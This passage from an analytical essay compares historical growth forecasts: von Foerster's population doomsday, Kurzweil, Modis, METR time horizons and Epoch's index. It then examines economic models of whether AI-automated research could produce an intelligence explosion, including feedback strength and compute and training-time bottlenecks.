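*Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* gives its date a margin of five and a half years either way, so von Foerster and his colleagues can't have meant the exact day seriously. The historian Alan MacEachern regards the paper as a kind of conjuring trick, since von Foerster was also a stage magician, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026). But the paper's formula fit past population estimates well, with a typical deviation of about 7 per cent over some hundred generations. Von Foerster and his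 colleagues explained this by arguing that animals that cannot communicate compete for food, so crowding slows their growth, whereas people form coalitions, so a larger population can work together more effectively against nature. Later arguments that more people produce more inventions are similar.

They also tested the method on the past. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the population figures available at the time. They said they were extrapolating only 4 per cent beyond their last observation, but they reached that figure by counting years from the birth of Christ, which is an arbitrary starting point. Measured by population, they were extrapolating from under 3 billion people to infinity. They knew that the formula failed for the distant past, because it put the first human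 being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |

For three decades the forecast looked too low. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. A bibliography by the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby lists two follow-ups in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Accounts differ slightly on when population fell behind the forecast. IBTimes UK dates this to about 1993, whereas Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026;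 Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994. The formula gives 5.6 billion for mid-1993, which is about the same as the population estimate for that year, so the crossover came at around that time.

The prediction failed because the growth rate of world population peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in remarks relayed by UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The formula needed the rate to climb from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 3 per cent in 1993 and 10 per cent in 2017. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent and is now below 1. Hyperbolic growth requires a rising percentage rate, so it ended within a few years of the formula's publication. Population stayed ahead of the curve for another thirty years only because it was growing faster than the formula required when the rate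 peaked. Doubling times are therefore a better test of whether growth is still hyperbolic than the population level, which can look right long after the percentage rate has stopped rising.

The global birth rate is now slightly less than half that of 1960, according to IBTimes UK, which is roughly the reduction von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended to keep population constant. About 8.3 billion people were alive when the predicted date passed, and the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International. An exponential forecast from 1960, at a steady 2 per cent a year, would have given about 11 billion for 2026, which is also too high, but by about a third. Some of the news coverage, including that of UA.News, wrongly described von Foerster's model as exponential, although an exponential curve would not have produced a date.

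### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil applied the same method to computers. In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, the points rise steadily through two world wars and the Depression.

They also run through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil held that each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits. In his account, engineers have more reason to develop the next technology as the current one slows, and they use the products of each stage to create the next. The chain therefore keeps up a pace that no single technology could sustain. On this view,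 Moore's law describes only the fifth stage, and progress would continue after it ended.

The line on Kurzweil's chart also bends upwards. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. The percentage growth rate was increasing exponentially, a pattern he called double exponential growth. This curve rises faster than an exponential one but never reaches infinity at a finite date, so Kurzweil's singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, as he acknowledged.

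He reached his two famous dates in *The Singularity Is Near* by comparing this curve with the brain's computing power. He estimated that imitating a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2020. Software would take longer, because it depended on scanning the brain in enough detail to copy its methods. He expected the software by 2029, and he expected a machine to pass the Turing test that same year. In that test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation.

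On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by 2045. If the world spent a trillion dollars on computing that year, its purchases would provide 10³⁵ calculations per second. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each come to 10²⁶, so the machines bought that year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains combined. Kurzweil thought a change of that size deserved to be called the singularity.

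Kurzweil's arithmetic works, but he chose the factor of a billion himself rather than deriving it from the curve. With a factor of one, the same figures would have put the singularity in the early 2020s. The calculation also requires computing power per dollar to double about every nine months from 2020 to 2045, so doubling times must keep shrinking. Hardware was already behind his prediction by 2020, when a graphics card costing roughly $1,000 performed about 3 × 10¹³ ordinary operations per second, about 1/300 of what he had predicted. Counting the much less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

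### Modis and the S-curve

Kurzweil's second type of chart covers the whole of history. It plots major events, such as the origin of life, the first stone tools and the invention of printing, and shows the intervals between them shrinking toward the present. He combined fifteen lists by different people and institutions to avoid the charge that he had picked events to suit his case. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had compiled some of these data, objected to how Kurzweil used them.

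In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis grouped the events from thirteen lists into 28 milestones and treated the time between milestones as a measure of how fast complexity was growing. He fitted an exponential curve to them and also a logistic one, the standard S-curve, which obeys

I' = k·I·(1 − I/L)

where *L* is a ceiling. While *I* is far below *L*, the last factor is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Growth in absolute terms peaks when *I* reaches half of *L*, and then slows. Modis preferred the logistic curve, on the quality of the fit and on common sense. It put the present close to the peak, so that the great changes of the future would come further and further apart. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that natural growth always follows S-curves in the end and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of one for an exponential.

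Modis was right to distrust the data. Milestones have no unit of measurement, and people who list them remember recent inventions in finer detail than ancient ones. The chart also plots time before the present on a logarithmic scale, so events that crowd together on it will appear to converge on the year its author drew it. But these faults weaken his own fit just as much. As he noted, the fit implies that the universe is about halfway through its life, and a list of human inventions is poor evidence for that.

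Kurzweil answered such critics by arguing that technologies form a chain, in which a new S-curve begins before the old one ends. Modis accepted that complexity had grown through a series of smaller S-curves but held that the series as a whole follows a larger one. They disagree about whether there will always be another technology, which fitting a curve to past milestones cannot settle. In 2021 Modis tried a more direct test. The exponential trend predicted about five milestones comparable to the transistor or the internet over the previous twenty years, and he found none. This result depends heavily on who draws up the list. ChatGPT was released to the public a year later, and many people making such a list today would probably include it.

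### Forecasts with dates

Some predictions of superhuman machines are old enough to check against events. The table below includes one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in his book *Mind Children* that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure.

| Forecast | Date given | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | Before 2000 | Wrong |
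| Moravec (1988): hardware equal to the brain for $10 million | By 2010 | Right on his estimate, in 2003 |
| Moravec (1988): the same for $1,000 | By 2030 | Right on his estimate, by about 2017 |
| Vinge (1993): intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005): hardware equal to the brain for $1,000 | About 2020 | Wrong on his estimate |
| Kurzweil (2005): a machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
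| Kurzweil (2005): the singularity | 2045 | Open |

Moravec's forecast was the most accurate, but it covered only hardware. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a cluster for about $5 million that reached his figure for computing power, yet no machine of that time could hold a conversation. Forecasters can use hardware trends to estimate when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but they need a separate assumption to predict when machines will become intelligent. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of a thousand, which is ten doublings, or ten to twenty years at the usual rates of hardware improvement.

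The Turing test forecast is closer to coming true than the table suggests. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute text conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on a much stricter version of the test, with interviews lasting hours. Vinge's forecast period has a few years left, and its end date no longer looks as early as it did when he set it.

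### METR's time horizon

Since about 2025, forecasters have been able to extrapolate the abilities of AI systems instead of the performance of their hardware. The measure they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was about 110 minutes.

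METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs each model on every task several times and fits a curve for the chance of success:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can run on its own. When models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

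The trend is steep, but its rate depends on which models a forecaster includes. The first estimate was a doubling every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the new scores mostly lay within the old margins of error. Using data to April 2026, Poleg gives METR's doubling time as about 188 days over the whole series and 129 days since 2023. Doubling every 188 days means growing about 4-fold per year, and doubling every 89 days means growing about 17-fold.

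Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that easy stretch between early 2023 and the end of 2024, which makes any trend line that includes those years steeper. This does not explain the later growth. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling time of under four months on the harder stretch.

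After that the measurements become unreliable. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it solves, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee notes that this uncertainty makes it unclear whether the acceleration of those months was real. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

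METR also compared different curves and found that, for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit an S-curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. Early data are therefore a poor guide to where growth will level off, and they do not show that it will continue indefinitely.

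The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and gives a reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Much of the extra speed came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. They could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it became a large part. Estimating how long the trend would last therefore required examining the causes of the growth as well as the curve.

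Forecasters who relied on the slower, longer trend have mostly been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached about half that horizon, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. A related measure covers tasks that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data to April 2026, its developers made a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the horizon of OpenAI's newest model was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

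### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are too contrived to be good evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. Errors in the timings would affect the level of the curve more than its slope. If METR's testers took three times as long as they should have, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The objection to the tasks is more serious, because models might improve more slowly at work that is hard to check.

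The evidence on this is mixed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less reliable data to study other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. In November 2026 METR published new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations for its own use, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

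Companies' records of their own work give lower figures than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that extending METR's trend gives 80 per cent horizons that are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and that the gap is widening.

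Naam has a strong case on the level of capability, since models that complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI are well short of the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in February. Whether the rate of progress also falls short depends on how reliably agents must succeed. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's figures, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's own trend. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, because agents improved a great deal on long tasks but still failed at many short ones. The calculation is crude, because it uses only two data points per month and extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported. But it suggests how progress on real work can follow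 the trend at a 50 per cent success rate while falling steadily behind it at 80 per cent.

### A second trend and what the lines forecast

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model and does not depend on human completion times. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at some 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 142 for o1 in December 2024, or about 9 points a year, and then to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 14 points a year.

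This looks like one change of pace followed by a steady climb, whereas the slope of a hyperbola would have kept rising. But the ECI scale, like the Elo scale in chess, has no natural unit, and a straight line in ECI points is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons. The period since 2024 is also short for telling these curves apart.

We can extend METR's line without deciding which of them is correct in the long run. The next table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and projects growth at each of METR's doubling times to the end of 2027, counting 167 working hours to a month.

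| Period the trend comes from | Doubling time | 50 per cent horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 188 days | About 155 hours, or one working month |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | About 500 hours, or three working months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 2,700 hours, or sixteen working months |

The starting point is uncertain by a factor of more than two in one direction and five in the other, and the figures apply to self-contained software tasks, not to whole jobs. Even on the slowest line, though, machines would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled professional a month, and would probably do so faster. Extrapolation therefore predicts that machines will outperform people at many kinds of intellectual work within a few years, without assuming that any machine designs another.

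Existing trends alone don't support the more dramatic forecasts for 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as expecting an intelligence explosion that year. It also quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The article attributes the recent alarm mainly to METR's study of Anthropic, which concluded that AI models were already speeding up the company's development of new ones.

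## Using AI systems as researchers: when progress is sustained and when it speeds up

Trend lines such as METR's and Epoch's show the output of AI research but not the effort that produced it. If that effort has been growing, the trend will slow once the growth in effort stops. Economists have looked for such hidden growth in many industries, and computer chips are the clearest example.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth of chip density with the number of researchers behind it. Density kept doubling about every two years, or growing by about 35 per cent a year (compounded continuously, as suits the equations below; this equals a rise of 41 per cent from one year to the next). But each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research effort had grown by about 7 per cent a year. Research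 productivity, measured as growth per researcher, fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an early version of the paper. Rising effort offset falling productivity, so density grew at a steady rate. Bloom and colleagues found the same combination in a range of other industries, products and firms.

Moore's law has therefore always depended on a growing research workforce. A forecaster who extends it for twenty years also assumes, usually without saying so, that this workforce will quadruple.

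Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. If that takes 25 times as many researchers, each adds over a million times more density than a researcher did then. On this view, only someone who treats exponential growth as normal would say that research has become less productive. This is a fair point about wording, and it again shows that how progress looks depends on the choice of scale. It doesn't change the forecast, because a constant growth rate needs more researchers every year however one describes their productivity.

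### The research-effort model

Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995:

g = δ · S^λ · A^(−β)

*A* is the level of the technology, *g* is its growth rate, *S* is research effort and *δ* is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent *λ* measures how well research effort adds up when many people work at once. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the growth rate by only 41 per cent, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If *β* is 0.2, the growth rate for a fixed research team halves each time the technology improves 32-fold.

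On a steady trend *g* is constant, so the boost from growing effort has to cancel the drag from growing difficulty exactly. The term S^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of the technology. Setting the two equal gives

growth of technology / growth of effort = λ/β = r

The ratio *r*, the feedback strength, is roughly the percentage by which the technology improves for each 1 per cent added to cumulative research effort. For chips it is 35/7, or 5.

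The equation also implies that progress slows if the number of researchers grows more slowly. Companies can raise the share of people who work in research, but only until they run out of people. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) explains that, in models of this type, population growth sets the long-run growth rate, while putting more of the economy into research mainly raises the level that technology reaches. If the number of chip researchers grew by 1 per cent a year, density would eventually grow by 5 per cent a year and double every 14 years instead of every two.

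Thorstad relies on these diminishing returns, but research effort can outgrow them. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), sharing methods and results helps because each contributor repeats less work. Recruiting AI systems as researchers could help by adding contributors.

### Chips with frozen, growing and self-recruiting research

Suppose that *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, which gives *r* the chip industry's value of 5, and that density initially grows at 35 per cent a year.

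If companies freeze research effort at its present level, the growth rate after *t* years is 0.35 / (1 + 0.07*t*). It falls to about 21 per cent after ten years and 15 per cent after twenty, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

If just enough AI systems join the research to keep total effort growing at 7 per cent a year, chip density keeps growing at 35 per cent a year. After twenty years the industry does four times as much research as at the start, perhaps with no more people, but a chart of chip density would not show that AI systems had joined.

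The outcome is very different if the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to chip density, because denser chips can run more of them. Effort *S* then grows with *A*, and the equation becomes

g = 0.35 · A^0.8

This is the hyperbolic growth law with *p* = 1 + λ − β = 1.8, and it reaches infinity after 1/(0.8 × 0.35) ≈ 3.6 years. The next table gives chip density under each assumption as a multiple of its starting value.

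| Years | Frozen effort | Effort growing at 7 per cent | AI researchers in proportion to density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 9.9 |
| 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 130 |
| 10 | 14 | 33 | Past the blow-up |
| 20 | 80 | 1,100 | Past the blow-up |

The self-recruiting case is an idealisation. It leaves out most of what makes chips slow to improve:

- AI systems do all of the research from the first day, and no task needs a person.
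- Each improved design reaches the AI researchers at once, although factories take years to build and old chips stay in use.
- Every extra AI researcher contributes as much as the one before.
- Research needs only researchers, without experiments, equipment or money.
- Transistors can shrink without limit.

Some of these omissions affect how fast the loop runs but not whether it speeds up or slows down. If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.1, *r* is still 5, but the formula takes 7.1 years to reach infinity instead of 3.6. A closed loop accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, and the difference between *λ* and *β* determines how quickly.

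A fixed delay in the loop is enough to prevent infinite growth at a finite date, under the condition on generation times in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If better chips reach the AI researchers only once a year, density in the example is about 10 times its starting value after four years, by which time the original formula has already reached infinity. It is 70 times the starting value after five years and 20,000 times after six. The delay removes the mathematical singularity, but anyone living through those years would hardly notice the difference. Delays protect against an explosion only if they are long compared with the doubling time, or if each step adds little.

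### Population and ideas

Something like the self-recruiting loop may have operated for most of human history, with people as the researchers. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared population with economic growth over the last million years and found that growth rates had increased substantially and had been roughly proportional to the number of people alive at the time, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. Kremer's equations for this loop produced hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity, the same shape as von Foerster's curve for world population.

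That loop broke in the twentieth century, when people began to have fewer children although they could afford to feed more. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (Alexander, 2019) argues that this is why von Foerster's forecast failed. The machinery of the Industrial Revolution had partly made up for slower population growth, but the economy was no longer turning its gains into additional researchers at the old rate. Alexander suggests that AI could restore the loop, because a company that can run AI researchers can turn money into research without waiting for people to be born and educated. Hyperbolic growth might then resume.

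The history supports the claim that such a feedback can exist, but it is weaker evidence for how strong an AI version would be. Estimates of population in the remote past are very rough, and many different curves fit a series in which almost all of the growth comes at the end. The loop also broke for a reason that a model fitted to earlier centuries could not have predicted. People chose to use their wealth for something other than larger families, even though neither food nor ideas had run out.

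AI companies face a similar choice, since a chip cannot serve customers and do research at the same time. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay disputing the forecast in *AI 2027*, doubts that companies would give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of scarce computing power. It notes that Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 graphics chips to make Llama 3. Companies seem to have changed their priorities since then. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 per cent, so it may still be small.

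### The software loop and its feedback strength

Most recent models concern AI software because it can improve without new factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that technology already has feedback loops, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. AI would be new in that it could do its own researchers' whole job.

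The simplest version assumes AI systems that can do AI research as well as people. The number of them a company can run equals its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If researchers halve the computing power each AI system needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to efficiency, just as it rose with density in the chip example, and progress accelerates if *r* for software is above 1. Ord points out that this is an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence, because the additional AI researchers are no cleverer than the first. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

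Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded from past rates of software improvement that the loop could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. But estimates of *r* for AI software are much less certain than those for Moore's law, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much research went into their algorithms.

The fullest recent estimate of *r* is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure software efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies have been growing two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues take research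 effort to be tripling too. Output and effort then grow at the same rate, so *r* is 1, exactly at the threshold.

An estimate of *r* = 1 is of little help in forecasting, because any error in it, or any weakness elsewhere in the loop, determines whether progress accelerates. In the chip example, by contrast, a closed loop would still accelerate if *r* fell by three-quarters. Other published rates of efficiency growth give values of *r* both above and below 1.

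### From efficiency to research effort

Cunningham and colleagues also drop the assumption that research effort rises one for one with efficiency. Better algorithms first have to produce more capable models, and these models then have to contribute more to research. Their condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up without any growth in staff or chips, multiplies three quantities:

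r × (gain in research effort from more capability) × (gain in capability from more efficiency) > 1

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds as much capability as a 1 per cent increase in training compute, about 0.065 points, so doubling either one adds about 4.5 points. With *r* = 1, the condition is met if one additional point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

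Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's own engineers reported a fourfold rise in research productivity over that range, which is very likely too high. If the rise had been that large, each point would have added about 9 per cent, but meeting the condition would have required a rise of about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be strengthening, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

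In the simplest version of the loop, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds a full 1 per cent to research effort. At 9 per cent per point, it adds about 0.6 per cent, so the loop would need an *r* of about 1.7 to accelerate.

The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of efficiency growth. The table below repeats the calculation for other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

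| Growth in software efficiency per year | Feedback strength *r* | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42 per cent |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

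On the highest estimate, the gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration to be under way. That is probably too strong, because the tenfold estimate dates from 2026, when companies were expanding their use of AI in research very quickly. Effort was therefore probably growing faster than threefold, which would lower *r* again. The range is still too wide for the calibration to support confidently forecasting an explosion or ruling one out.

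Ord argues on mathematical grounds that measurements over a limited period can be evidence for or against an explosion but cannot settle the matter, because the feedback may strengthen or weaken at levels that nobody has reached. If the measured value is near the threshold, small errors in it also lead to completely different predictions.

### How large and how fast?

An accelerating feedback loop might still reach the limits of software after a few doublings. Davidson and Houlden (2025) model this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* using four inputs: the initial jump in the pace of progress once AI systems take over the research, the feedback strength *r*, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Forethought's overall forecast is a probability of about 60 per cent that a software explosion would compress more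 than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. These years are measured at the recent pace of progress, which came from both better software and more chips, whereas the explosion would rely on software alone.

The analysis illustrates such a jump with an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a million-fold gain in software efficiency might mean. A company might go from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast, to 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each of the 30 million would surpass a top human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a median one. Without counting this extra ability, the workforce would do 3.6 billion expert-years of thinking per year, up from 900,000.

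Davidson and Houlden call their model extremely basic and put little faith in its specific numbers. They are right to be cautious, because the forecast depends on four uncertain inputs, one of which is close to the value where the model's behaviour changes. The range of outcomes is more useful. They give substantial weight to a burst of a few years' progress and much less to the decade or more of progress that the dramatic versions of the hypothesis require.

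Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis now argue that a weak version, with much less growth, would be nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one. Ord similarly argues that if automated research merely made everything happen ten times as fast, the shape of the curve would not change, but the world would go through a decade of AI progress every year.

He expects an explosion, if one occurs, to pass through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at a pace set by human researchers. It becomes faster than exponential as AI systems take over more of the work and shorten each cycle of improvement. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the technology approaches its limits. On this account, the importance of the acceleration depends on how much the second exponential rate exceeds the first.

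### Running out of compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Josh You of Epoch estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power for the final training of the models it released, and the rest for experiments. If a company had a thousand times as many AI systems working as researchers but no more chips, they would have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

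How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily research labour can replace the compute used for experiments. In the standard formula, if both inputs matter equally at the start, adding labour while compute stays fixed can raise research output without limit when *σ* is 1 or more. At *σ* = 0.8 it can raise output at most sixteenfold, and at *σ* = 0.5 it can at most double it. When *σ* is close to zero, more labour adds almost nothing.

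Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is the first attempt to estimate *σ* for leading AI companies, and its two models give opposite results. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate on existing chips. In the alternative, which allows for experiments that need more compute as the largest models grow, *σ* is about zero and the loop stalls. The method infers *σ* from how companies responded to changes in wages and the price of compute, so it depends on companies having chosen their spending well. Data on both prices are also scarce. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials instead.

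The two models differ in whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If results on a small model reliably carry over to a large one, more efficient software lets the same chips run ever more experiments, and cleverer researchers can choose better ones. If they do not, each test has to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve. Eth and Davidson believe that AI researchers would find ways around the shortage of computing power, but the evidence does not yet show how much these would help.

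Compute for training could run short too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute is stuck at 10, capability cannot exceed 100, even if efficiency rises from 10 to 1,000. They also suggest, more hopefully for supporters, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing, and might find others if it stopped.

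A further reply is that the stock of chips would not stay fixed. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, and this loop already operates within AI companies. Forethought estimates that each of the three feedback loops it describes could increase effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Those limits are too remote to help predict timing. The hardware loops would also start gradually, so investors might run out of money before the loops became strong.

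### The length of a training run

Training a leading model from scratch takes months. Even if AI systems thought of all the improvements in an afternoon, those improvements would not produce better AI researchers until the next model was trained. Eth and Davidson treat this as a second bottleneck and again see possible ways around it, such as using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of building larger models.

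If this were repeated indefinitely, the generation time would shrink towards zero, as in the halving sum, but Ord thinks the length of a run is much more likely to reach some minimum. Other feedback loops are faster. An AI system can rewrite the software that surrounds a model in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes the system a good researcher, and the gains would soon run out while the model itself stayed the same. Hardware loops can be much slower, since developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

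A minimum training cycle of a few months would rule out the intelligence explosion in days or hours that some accounts describe. It would still allow very fast progress over several years if each generation were much better than the last. Ord suggests that regulators ask companies to report how long their training cycles take, because steadily shorter cycles would be an early sign of acceleration.

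### Tasks that AI systems cannot do

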